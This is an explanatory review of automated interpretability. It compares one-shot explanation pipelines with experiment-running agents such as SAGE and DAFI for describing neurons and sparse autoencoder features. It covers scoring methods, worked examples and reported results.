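# Agents that run experiments compared with one-shot pipelines for explaining neural network components

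## What is a one-shot explanation pipeline, and what does an agent add?

Automated interpretability uses language models to explain in plain words what the parts of a neural network do. The network under study is called the subject model. A second language model, the explainer, receives evidence about one part of the subject model and writes a short description, such as "this neuron is active on phrases about deadlines." Most such descriptions come from a one-shot pipeline, in which the explainer receives a fixed set of evidence and answers once. An agent proposes a hypothesis, chooses an experiment to run on the subject model, and uses the result to revise the hypothesis, usually over several rounds.

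People want these explanations partly for safety reasons. A model's outputs alone may not show whether it relies on biased rules of thumb or deceives its users, so OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the company's summary of a project published in May 2023, proposes looking inside the model. People had done that by hand, neuron by neuron, which is hard to do for networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. The explanations also have more everyday uses. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research lab Transluce described 458,752 neurons in a Llama chat model so that users could search for neurons by meaning and edit them to change the model's behaviour.

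### Components and activating examples

A component is any part of the subject model small enough to describe on its own. The oldest choice is the neuron, a single unit in one of the network's layers. A neuron has a numerical value, called its activation, at every token (a word or a piece of one). Attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, are also components. Neurons are awkward to study because most are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

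Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this. An SAE is a small network that takes the subject model's activation vector x at some layer and rewrites it as a much longer vector f, in which nearly every entry is zero:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_pre) + b_e),  x̂ = W_d f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the W's and b's are learned weights. Training lowers the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty λ‖f‖₁, which keeps f sparse. Each entry of f is a feature and corresponds to a direction in the model's activation space. Researchers hope that a feature stands for one thing where a neuron stands for several, but *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many features are polysemantic in practice. Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to work out what each one means afterwards, and a single layer's dictionary can hold 131,000 of them.

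This work starts from activating examples, which are texts from a corpus on which the component is strongly active. Explanations based on these texts are input-side, meaning that they describe what makes the component active. An output-side explanation describes how the component's activity affects the model's output. Some components have a simple description on only one side. For example, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, report a feature of Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple rule covers the texts that activate it.

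### The pipeline, from 2023 to Delphi

The one-shot pipeline comes from the paper behind OpenAI's summary, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons in one family of layers of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest single activations and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens and their activations. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of the neuron. To score the description, the team gave it to a simulator, also GPT-4, which predicted the neuron's activations on unseen excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted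 and real activations.

Most explanations scored poorly, though a little over 1,000 neurons reached 0.8 or more. A later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little causal effect. The layout of the evidence was part of the problem. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token list with ordinary text followed by the tokens that activated the neuron most strongly, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. This raised the mean score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 with GPT-3.5 as the explainer, but made no significant difference with GPT-4.

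The 2023 project also included an experiment that went beyond a single answer. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation, was given the neuron's responses to them, and revised the explanation. OpenAI reported that this raised the scores. This kind of testing is therefore as old as the pipeline that agents now compete with. OpenAI said it wanted models to form and test hypotheses of any kind, as a human researcher does.

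EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, adapted the pipeline to SAE features and released it as an open-source library, now called Delphi. In the version Paulo and colleagues describe, the library records feature activations over 10 million tokens of web text. It then shows the explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed after the text. Explaining a million features this way costs about $200. To score an explanation, a judge model uses it to predict which texts or tokens activate the feature, which costs far less than simulation.

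The choice of those 40 examples strongly affects the explanation. If they are all top activating examples, the explanation tends to be concise and specific but to miss the feature's weaker activity. If they come evenly from every tenth of the activation range, the explanation can be so broad that it means very little. A July 2024 post by EleutherAI illustrates both errors with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

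Some features never reach the explainer. On average, 15% of the features in a layer of the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the library had no examples of them to give it.

The one-shot pipeline is still the usual procedure. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) describes a similar pipeline as typical, in which researchers sample some documents, ask a language model for a description of ten to twenty tokens, and then simulate. Neuronpedia, a public website where researchers browse and label features, still offers OpenAI's 2023 prompt as *oai_token-act-pair*.

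### Designs between one pass and full autonomy

Some designs fall between this pipeline and an agent that runs its own investigation. The smallest change is to keep the single pass but give the explainer more evidence. For example, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* prompt shows the explainer the 24 tokens around each activation peak, along with the ten output tokens the feature most promotes. Evidence can also come from interventions, which are changes researchers make inside the subject model while it runs.

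Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave Claude Opus 4.1 a whole dossier on each component:

- attention patterns, which show where a head is looking;
- the logit lens, which translates a layer's intermediate state into the words it favours;
- activation patching, which swaps in the component's output from a different prompt and measures what changes in the model's answer.

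The researchers had settled all of these experiments beforehand, and Claude interpreted the results in one go.

Adding more to an explainer's prompt does not always improve its explanations. When EleutherAI tried adding step-by-step reasoning, activation strengths and the tokens each component promotes, scores did not rise significantly. The explainer often focused on irrelevant details and wrote vaguer descriptions, possibly because it was too small a model.

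A one-shot pipeline can also use extra computation to generate more candidate descriptions. For their database, Choi and colleagues generated 25 candidates per neuron, varying the examples in the prompt each time, then scored every candidate on held-out texts and kept the best. For one neuron in Llama's last layer, a candidate about technical information and official documentation scored 0.01, one about capital letters scored 0.28, and one about word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. This kind of best-of-N selection can correct a bad first guess. But every candidate is still based on texts already in the corpus, and the pipeline doesn't write new texts to decide between two good candidates.

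The test-and-revise loop introduces new inputs. Researchers fix the order of the steps, and the explainer supplies the content. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have the explainer write 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not, for each hypothesis. The system measures the real activations and ranks the competing hypotheses on seven metrics. The explainer then proposes revisions aimed at the weakest scores, for a fixed number of rounds, usually around five. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando argue that one-shot labels rest on limited evidence and are brittle under counterexamples. *NeuronScope* (2026) also passes an explanation through a set sequence of specialised models and revises it using activation feedback. Developers usually call such systems agents, which is fair because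 the explainer chooses the test texts and receives the results, but it has little control over what kind of experiment comes next.

In the most autonomous systems, the agent chooses which experiments to run. MAIA, an agent for image models that Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise in *Automated Interpretability*, can fetch the images that most activate a component, generate new images, or edit an existing one and measure the effect. It decides which of these to do and when to stop. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent the same kinds of tools they had used to compile their one-pass dossier. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and specifies the next experiments, including the wording of the prompts. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component.

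*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) reverses the task by giving the agent a concept and requiring it to find the matching feature. The agent can send up to 64 texts of its own per request. It revises both the texts and its candidate features as the activations come back, then submits a single feature.

### A worked example: "n't" or "can't"

A single feature shows what a written test adds. Han and colleagues ran SAGE, a test-and-revise loop, on feature 24625 in layer 23 of Qwen3-4b, a small open-weight model. The feature belongs to a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce a layer's output from its input, but the task of explaining it is the same. The one-pass label from Neuronpedia described English negative contractions in "n't". SAGE started from ten top activating examples, wrote several hypotheses, and then wrote sentences to test them. The feature had zero activation in tests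 with "won't" and "don't". SAGE's final label describes a much narrower feature that detects the "'t" directly after "can", with moderate activations and "occasional spillover". GPT-5 wrote both labels, so a stronger explainer cannot account for the difference, although SAGE called it many more times.

The top examples could not have settled whether the component is active on every "n't" contraction (the broad hypothesis, B) or on "can't" alone (the narrow hypothesis, N). Suppose all ten top examples contain "can't". Both hypotheses predict activity on each of them, since every "can't" is an "n't" contraction. A careful explainer might reply that if B were true, a "won't" or a "don't" should have appeared somewhere among the ten, so the absence of both is some evidence against B.

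Ten top examples that all contain "can't" may be very weak evidence that a feature responds only to "can't", because the pipeline picked them for how strongly they activate the feature. A feature that responds to all contractions, but slightly more to "can't", could have the same top ten. The examples may therefore be about as likely under either hypothesis, in which case they barely change the odds between the two.

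For a sentence such as "I won't go", B predicts activity and N predicts none, so a reading of zero is very unlikely under B and expected under N. The clearest test compares two counterfactual inputs, "I can't go" and "I won't go", which differ only in the word before the "'t". Any difference in activation on the "'t" must come from that word. A zero on one sentence alone could have another cause, such as the sentence being too short or too odd to activate the feature. SAGE partly allows for this by letting the loop keep a contradicted hypothesis for the time being and try a different text.

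The same ambiguity appears on Neuronpedia in feature 1996 at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini each labeled it in one pass, using the same 2023 prompt. GPT-3.5's label covers "n't" contractions in general, and GPT-4o-mini's covers only "doesn't". The words that the feature most promotes don't help to choose between the labels, since they include "necessarily", "bother" and "exactly", which could follow "doesn't" or several other contractions. Testing the feature on a few sentences with "isn't" and "won't" would probably decide between them.

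Such sentences can also come from sources other than an agent. Sampling weaker activations, as Delphi does, would expose a broad feature, because "won't" would show up lower in the range. The near misses may well be in the corpus already. For another Qwen3-4b transcoder feature, Neuronpedia lists a search corpus of 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens, about two million tokens, and ordinary English text of that length contains "won't" many times. But there is little reason to look for "won't" until somebody suspects that the feature responds to "n't". *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* automates part of that search by using similarity to find sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. These are better than random sentences at exposing labels that are too broad. A one-shot explainer that had seen "won't" with an activation of zero might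 have written "can't" at the first attempt.

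## How can one explanation be shown to be better than another?

An explanation of a component predicts how the component behaves, so researchers score it by testing that prediction. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treats an input-side explanation as the claim that a neuron activates on every text about some concept and on no other text. The claim fails if the explanation is too broad, as when a feature that detects "can't" is labeled "n't", or too narrow. Most scores detect one of these errors much better than the other, so an agent whose experiments mostly narrow its explanations may score higher than a one-shot pipeline on one measure and lower on another.

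### Scores that use existing texts

The simulation score from OpenAI's 2023 project is the Pearson correlation between the activation s_i that the simulator predicts for each token i and the real activation a_i:

r = Σ(a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √(Σ(a_i − ā)² · Σ(s_i − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions have a perfect positive linear relation to the real activations, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. In their tests of SAGE, Han and colleagues use the term "predictive accuracy" for this correlation, averaged over held-out texts with high, medium and low activations.

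Correlation is higher when an explanation identifies both the right tokens and the relative strength of the activity. How well it exposes labels that are too broad depends on the texts used. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small "top-and-random" sample, which mixes the most strongly activating texts with random ones. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the effect of this sampling in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. They took the correct concept for a neuron and randomly doubled the number of inputs labelled as containing it, which should lower any reliable score. The correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons with uniform sampling, but for only 60% with top-and-random sampling.

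Detection replaces the predicted strengths with a yes-or-no question. A judge model reads the explanation and a text, and says whether the text activates the component. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating texts. Since the two groups are the same size, the judge's accuracy is

detection = ½(h + 1 − b)

where h is the share of activating texts that the judge accepts and b is the share of non-activating texts that it wrongly accepts.

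Fuzzing is a similar test at the level of tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and identifies those in which the right tokens are marked. An explanation that names the right tokens but not the context they need, such as "the word stop" for a feature that requires "don't stop", can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason. They also asked people to rate how well 81 explanations fitted particular texts. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so none of the three is a close substitute for human judgement.

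### Scores that use newly written texts

Generative accuracy reverses the direction of the test. A language model sees only the explanation and writes N texts that should activate the component. In Han and colleagues' version, a text counts as a success if its highest activation is more than half of M, the highest activation among the ten top examples:

generative accuracy = (number of texts with highest activation > M/2) / N

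Generative accuracy favours narrow explanations. If a feature is active on every negative contraction, a model told only that it detects "can't" will write ten sentences with "can't" and may score 100%. Oikarinen and colleagues show that scores built on generated inputs are generally biased towards concepts that are too specific, because they leave out inputs that the generator didn't write. SAGE's threshold adds to this bias, since texts written from an accurate description of a feature's weaker activity count as failures. Han and colleagues say that generative accuracy measures causal validity, but it tests only whether writing a certain kind of text activates the feature, not what the feature then causes in the model.

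Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, pair this kind of test with a second one. Their agent, DAFI, writes both input-side and output-side explanations. To score an input-side explanation, a language model writes a set P of texts that should activate the feature and a set B of near misses, which are close in meaning but fall outside the explanation. With f(x) for the feature's activation on text x and τ for a threshold, the two scores are

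activation coverage = share of texts in P with f(x) > τ
boundary rejection = share of texts in B with f(x) ≤ τ

and DAFI's Input score is their harmonic mean:

Input score = 2 × coverage × rejection / (coverage + rejection)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. For example, coverage of 1.0 and rejection of 0.2 give 0.33, while an ordinary average would give 0.6. For a set of features, however, Liu and colleagues average coverage and rejection separately before combining them. If half the features had perfect coverage and no rejection, and the other half had the reverse, every feature would score 0 but the set would score 0.5. Failures on individual features can therefore be missed in the combined score, although Liu and colleagues also require each feature to reach 0.8 on both measures to pass.

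Boundary rejection detects an explanation that leaves out activating texts just beyond its boundary. It is not a general test for broad labels, because near misses lie outside the explanation, and a very broad label pushes them far from the texts that activate the feature. For example, the feature that is active only on "can't" might be explained as "negative contractions". The near misses might be "do not" and "I'm", which leave the feature inactive, so boundary rejection is perfect. The error appears in activation coverage, when a text with "won't" fits the explanation but fails to activate the feature.

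The near misses can also be sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the component inactive, as in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*. A judge then has to reject these sentences using only the explanation. This test catches "negative contractions" directly, because the sentences to reject now include one with "won't".

### How two scores can rank the same explanations differently

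Suppose a feature is active whenever a text mentions getting money back for a purchase. It is also weakly active on a few shopping complaints that don't mention money back. One method explains the feature broadly as "customers complaining about a purchase", and another explains it narrowly as "getting money back for a purchase".

For detection, we draw 100 activating texts. Eighty are complaints that ask for money back, five are other texts about refunds (such as a shop's returns policy), and 15 are complaints that don't mention refunds. The broad explanation covers 95 of these and the narrow one covers 85. Among 100 random non-activating texts, one is a complaint and none is about refunds. If the judge applies each explanation perfectly, the broad one scores ½(0.95 + 0.99) = 97%, and the narrow one scores ½(0.85 + 1) = 92.5%.

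To measure boundary rejection, a language model writes ten near misses for each explanation. For the broad explanation, it writes shopping texts that contain no complaint, such as good reviews, returns policies and thank-you notes. Four of them mention refunds and activate the feature, so boundary rejection is 0.6. For the narrow explanation, it writes texts about exchanges, discounts and late parcels. One of these, a complaint, activates the feature, so boundary rejection is 0.9.

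For each explanation, the model also writes ten texts that should activate the feature if that explanation is correct. Four of the ten complaints it writes for the broad explanation ask for money back, and all four activate the feature. Only one of the other six does. All ten texts it writes about getting money back, for the narrower explanation, activate the feature.

| Score | "Customers complaining about a purchase" | "Getting money back for a purchase" |
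|---|---|---|
| Detection, random non-activating texts | 97% | 92.5% |
| Detection, non-activating complaints | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| Activation coverage | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Boundary rejection | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Harmonic mean of the last two | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Detection scores the broad explanation higher because random texts rarely test it. In the formula, b is the share of ordinary text that the explanation wrongly covers. Even a very loose explanation covers only a small part of a web corpus, so b stays near zero. Broadening an explanation to cover another 1% of the corpus lowers the score by only half a percentage point. The score rises overall if the change also captures more than 1% of the activating texts that the explanation had missed.

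A detection test in which half the texts activate the feature hides how often the broad explanation wrongly predicts activity at real frequencies. Paulo and colleagues put activating examples at less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for an SAE feature. If exactly 0.01% of texts activate the invented feature, a million texts contain 100 that do. If 1% of the million are complaints, the broad explanation covers 10,000 texts, of which about 95 activate the feature. When it predicts activity, it is wrong about 99% of the time, although its detection score is 97%.

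Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness across real neurons. Accuracy on equal-sized groups is equivalent to balanced accuracy, which fell noticeably for only 54% of neurons when they doubled the labels at random. The F1 score fell for 99.8%. It is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of activating texts that the explanation covers) and precision (the share of covered texts that activate the component), so it falls when an explanation covers many inactive texts. In their simulations, nearly every score could detect the extra labels when a concept appeared in more than 10% of inputs, but several no longer could as the concept became rarer. Only five of the 18 scores they examined were reliable against both broad and narrow errors.

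Another remedy is to choose harder non-activating texts. If 100 complaints that don't activate the feature replace the 100 random texts in the example, the broad explanation wrongly covers all of them and its detection score falls to 47.5%, while the narrow explanation still scores 92.5%. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of non-activating examples needs more work.

The narrow explanation still misses 15% of the activating texts, and a detection score measures that gap better than ten texts written from the explanation can. A comparison of two methods should therefore report both kinds of score and show the parts of each separately.

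### Scores for effects on the model's output

Output-side explanations need different tests. DAFI's Output score starts from an intervention. The agent amplifies the feature on a text that activates it and records the change Δ(v) in the logit of each token v, which is the model's raw score for that token as the next one. It keeps the 30 largest increases and the 30 largest decreases. A judge then marks the tokens that match the explanation:

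coverage = Σ Δ(v) over matching promoted tokens / Σ Δ(v) over all promoted tokens
penalty = Σ |Δ(v)| over matching suppressed tokens / Σ Δ(v) over all promoted tokens
Output score = coverage − penalty

Suppose the intervention raises the logits of "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and "small" by 1, and lowers that of "fierce" by 1.5. The explanation "affectionate words" matches "cute" and "lovely", so it scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Words that describe animals" matches all three promoted tokens but also "fierce", so it scores 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. Without the penalty for matching "fierce", the vaguer explanation would score higher. Liu and colleagues added the penalty because their first version counted only promoted tokens, and a broad description could cover all of them. The judge is still a source of error. When a second model rescored the same explanations, it agreed with the first on 87% of the decisions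 about which ones passed.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score uses generated text instead of single tokens. The subject model continues a prompt once normally and once with the intervention, and a scorer model measures how much more probable the explanation E becomes after reading the altered text:

intervention score = average of [log p(E | altered text) − log p(E | normal text)]

A very strong intervention can make the output so uniform that it is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities on average. Agents need the same precaution because they may choose their own intervention strength.

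### When the score depends on the feature

An explanation may score low because the feature itself is hard to interpret. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, point out that the usual scores mix the quality of the explanation with how interpretable the feature is. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate the two by leaving the explanation out. They give 15 texts that activate a feature to GPT-4.1-mini and ask it for ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

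Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B, then removed those that were too rare or that stopped activating when the examples were shortened. This left 2,061 features, of which 1,347 had explanations that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test. Even among these 1,347 features, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. The low sensitivity doesn't seem to be because GPT-4.1-mini imitated the examples poorly. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating examples.

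If a feature has a sensitivity of 0.5, texts written from a perfect description of its activating examples would activate it only about half the time. A one-shot pipeline and an agent may both score poorly on such features, which makes the difference between them look smaller. But sensitivity might sometimes be low because the feature depends on a condition that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1-mini could see in 15 examples. An agent could then find the condition by experiment and score well above 0.5. Measuring sensitivity on the same features would help show where an agent has room to improve on the one-shot explanation.

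*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines remain competitive with fully trained sparse autoencoders on four common measures. A detection score of 90% is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has captured something the subject model learned. The difference between the scores of two explanations of the same feature is more informative than either score alone.

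An explanation can also be accurate without being specific to its feature. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". On average, knowing a feature's label narrows the choice only to the equivalent of about seven equally likely features. Detection misses this problem because it tests each explanation against one feature at a time. Two features with the same label that are active on the same test texts get the same score.

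McCann's proposed remedy, the discrimination score, compares feature f with k other features that tend to be active on the same texts. For each neighbour g, it takes a text t⁺ that activates f but not g, and a text t⁻ that activates g but not f:

discrimination = average over neighbours g of P[J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E)]

J is the judge's estimate of whether a text activates the feature that E describes. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the chance level. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score.

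The 82% figure probably overstates how often a random sample of features would share labels. Many of the most common labels in McCann's data concern singular and plural forms, and most labels are no more than three words long. Some features that share a label may also represent the same concept at different layers. McCann expects features to share machine-written labels even more often but did not measure this. Agents might do better, since SAGE's explanations are often longer and list cases that leave the feature inactive. However, distinguishing a feature from its neighbours would add little to their scores on an ordinary detection test. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) count the ability to distinguish a feature from its neighbours, together with success on hard negatives and counterexamples,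 as the strongest evidence for a feature description. They treat a label supported only by selected activating examples as weak evidence.

### What a fair comparison needs

To show that experimenting itself improves explanations, researchers need to give the agent and the one-shot pipeline the same explainer model, the same kinds of evidence and the same number of candidate explanations. They also need to score both on test data that neither has already used.

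Both methods have to use the same explainer model, because stronger models write better explanations in a single pass. In its 2023 project, OpenAI found that average scores rose with the explainer's capabilities. Han and colleagues used GPT-5 for both SAGE and the Neuronpedia baseline. They also gave both methods the same top activating examples, measured activations in the same way, and used the same procedure to select features and test sentences.

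Even with these controls, SAGE had more evidence than the baseline, which saw only top examples. SAGE also saw how the feature responded to sentences it had written, including near misses. If SAGE's explanation is better, the near misses may have helped regardless of who chose them. A stricter control would give the one-shot explainer a similar set of near misses, with their activations, in its single prompt. The fixed dossier that Haklay and colleagues compiled for Claude is one such control. Comparing an agent with both versions of the one-shot pipeline would show how much of any improvement comes from richer evidence and how much comes from choosing each test based on the last result.

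A method that considers several candidate explanations can discard bad ones, which gives it an advantage even if it learns nothing from its experiments. SAGE began with four hypotheses per feature and could revise or reject each one, whereas the baseline produced one explanation. Best-of-N selection controls for this advantage if the baseline generates as many candidates as the agent considers and the score used to choose among them is separate from the final test.

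Oikarinen and colleagues say that the data used to evaluate an explanation should not overlap with the data used to write it. An agent can violate this rule without seeing any test text in advance if it revises its explanation to raise the test score. After each round, DAFI checks its Input and Output scores and repairs whichever explanation falls short. It keeps the best round, and Liu and colleagues report the scores from that round. They compare DAFI's Input score with that of SAGE, which did not use this score to guide its revisions. Part of DAFI's advantage could be luck in the selected round. An explanation with a true coverage of 0.8 will reach 0.9 or more on ten new texts about 38% of the time. A cleaner test would freeze both explanations, have a different model write new texts from each, and add the same hard non-activating texts for both methods.

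## Do agents describe what activates a feature more accurately?

Whether agents describe what activates a feature more accurately depends mostly on how the explanations are scored. New texts that a language model writes from an agent's explanation activate the feature about twice as often as texts written from a one-shot explanation. When a judge or a simulator applies the explanations to existing texts, agents score slightly higher, and in one comparison the agent scored slightly lower. The main positive result comes from SAGE, and the main null result comes from an agent built on Delphi.

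### How SAGE tests its hypotheses

SAGE divides the work between four roles, and GPT-5 played all of them in the experiments. The explainer reads the feature's ten top activating examples and writes four hypotheses about what activates it. Its prompt asks for specific claims, such as "Python import statements" where a looser answer would be "programming", and for at least one claim about what leaves the feature inactive. For each hypothesis, the designer writes a text that should strongly activate the feature if the hypothesis is right. The subject model processes the text, and the analyzer compares the activation with the prediction. It then chooses one of four moves:

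- accept the hypothesis, if the text activates the feature as predicted;
- reject it, if repeated tests fail or keep contradicting it;
- refine it, if the result fits only in part, and test the new wording with a new text;
- "refute" it, if the result contradicts the prediction outright. Despite the name, SAGE keeps the hypothesis for now and tries a different text to find out what went wrong.

The loop runs until SAGE has accepted or rejected every hypothesis, or has used up its turns. The reviewer then reads all the hypotheses and their test results. It can request two or three more test sentences per hypothesis, but after three such reviews it must give a final explanation. This explanation combines the accepted hypotheses, so the explanation of a polysemantic feature can have several parts.

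The reviewer's extra sentences can include some that should not activate the feature. These matter because successful tests with "can't", however many there are, would not show that a feature also responds to "won't".

Some of SAGE's explanations correct mistakes in the one-shot labels. The one-shot label for a feature in GPT-OSS-20b described land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems, animals or planets, but SAGE found that the feature responds to the word "terrestrial" itself and to the fragment "restrial". SAGE's explanation of a feature in Qwen3-4b describes a pattern that no topic label would have captured: the feature is active on "amnesty" but not on "Amnesty International", and on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong" but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster".

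In other cases the tests mainly confirm the one-shot label. Neuronpedia's label for one Gemma-2-2b feature described the locks that coordinate threads in computer code. SAGE found that "He turned the lock on the door" doesn't activate the feature, as most readers of the original label would have expected.

### SAGE's results in twelve settings

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's one-shot method on three subject models. They chose ten random features from each of four layers (3, 7, 11 and 23) in each model, for a total of 120 features across 12 settings. GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods. The table averages each model's results over its four layers.

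| Subject model | Generative accuracy, one-shot | Generative accuracy, SAGE | Predictive accuracy, one-shot | Predictive accuracy, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4b | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| All 12 settings | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

SAGE had higher generative accuracy than the one-shot method in all 12 settings. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen only about once in 4,000 tries, so there is little doubt that SAGE does better on this measure. The size of the gain in any one setting is much less certain, because each average covers only ten features. The gains range from 0.11 in layer 11 of Qwen3-4b to 0.55 in layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b. The paper's largest headline figure, a 458% improvement, comes from the 0.55 gain. The percentage is so large partly because the one-shot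 score was only 0.12.

Predictive accuracy, the correlation between simulated and real activations, rose in 11 of the 12 settings and stayed the same in the other. Four settings accounted for over 70% of the total gain. The average gain in the remaining eight was 0.03.

### Why generative accuracy rose so much more

A model that writes texts from an explanation has to produce the trigger on its own. Given the label "land-based contexts such as habitats", it might write about lions on the savanna and never use the word "terrestrial", so none of its texts would activate the feature. For predictive accuracy, the simulator reads real texts, and the activating ones already contain the trigger. Even with the vague label, the simulator is likely to give "terrestrial" a high value.

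Suppose a text has ten tokens, and the feature has an activation of 10 on "terrestrial" and zero on the rest. A simulator given SAGE's explanation predicts these activations exactly, so the correlation is 1. A simulator given the vague label also predicts 10 for "terrestrial", but it predicts 4 for "habitat" and 4 for "animals" as well. This error lowers the correlation by only 0.13, to 0.87, although it could bring generative accuracy down to zero.

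SAGE also has an advantage on generative accuracy because the test repeats a step from SAGE's own loop. In that step, GPT-5 writes texts from each hypothesis and keeps the hypotheses whose texts activate the feature. The test does the same check on the final explanation, and the one-shot explainer has no such step. The gain is still useful to anyone who wants to write inputs that activate a feature. But the rise from 0.64 to 0.71 on the other score is closer to an independent check on whether SAGE describes the feature better.

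Some of SAGE's remaining failures may come from the features or the tests rather than the explanations. Its generative accuracy was only 0.23 and 0.28 in the two deepest Qwen3-4b layers, where some features may have the kind of low sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in Gemma. SAGE's test sentences may also be too short for some features, because the reviewer's prompt specifies three to ten words and a feature may need a paragraph of context.

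### Other explainers on similar tests

One-shot explanations also improve a great deal when a better model writes them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with SAGE, measured generative accuracy for Neuronpedia labels by three different models, in two layers each of Gemma-2-9b, Gemma-2-27b and Llama-3.1-8b. Averaged over the six layers, the default labels by GPT-4o-mini scored 27%, GPT-5's scored 41%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scored 43%, though GPT-5's labels did slightly worse than the default ones in one layer of Gemma-2-27b. The average gain of 13 to 16 points, without any experiments, is about half of what SAGE gained over its baseline. An agent that runs on a new model will therefore look better than it is if researchers compare it with labels by an older model.

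He and colleagues then trained their own explainer, which averaged 49%. They add the feature's direction, as a vector, to the explainer's activations, and the explainer describes it in words without seeing any activating examples. They first trained it to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. Next, they had it write several candidate labels for each of a new set of features, had another model write texts from each label, and measured how strongly those texts activated the feature. They trained the explainer to prefer the label whose texts activated the feature most strongly over a plausible label that did clearly worse, and repeated the process once.

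One of their examples is a Gemma-2-9b feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development and programming syntax. A text written from that label, about a button in an HTML template, did not activate the feature. The trained explainer's label named the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from it activated the feature more strongly than any of the feature's recorded examples.

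The trained explainer gets the same kind of feedback as SAGE, but only during training, and it runs no experiments when it explains a new feature. Its training also rewards nearly the same thing that generative accuracy measures, so it too had practice at what it was tested on. On a separate input score, it came first in five of the six layers. In the sixth, it scored 84%, while the GPT-5 and Claude labels both scored 86%. We can't tell from these figures whether it is better than SAGE, because the two projects used different features and mostly different subject models.

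A direct test of SAGE by another team was less favourable. Liu and colleagues ran it on 100 features of Gemma-2-2b and scored the results with their Input score, which combines activation coverage with boundary rejection and so includes near misses. SAGE scored 78.3%, and their own agent, DAFI, scored 91.4%. DAFI's first guesses, made from Neuronpedia's activating examples before any refinement, scored 82.1% on what appear to be the same 100 features, almost four points above SAGE's finished explanations. The comparison is a little unfair to SAGE, because Liu and colleagues built DAFI around this score.

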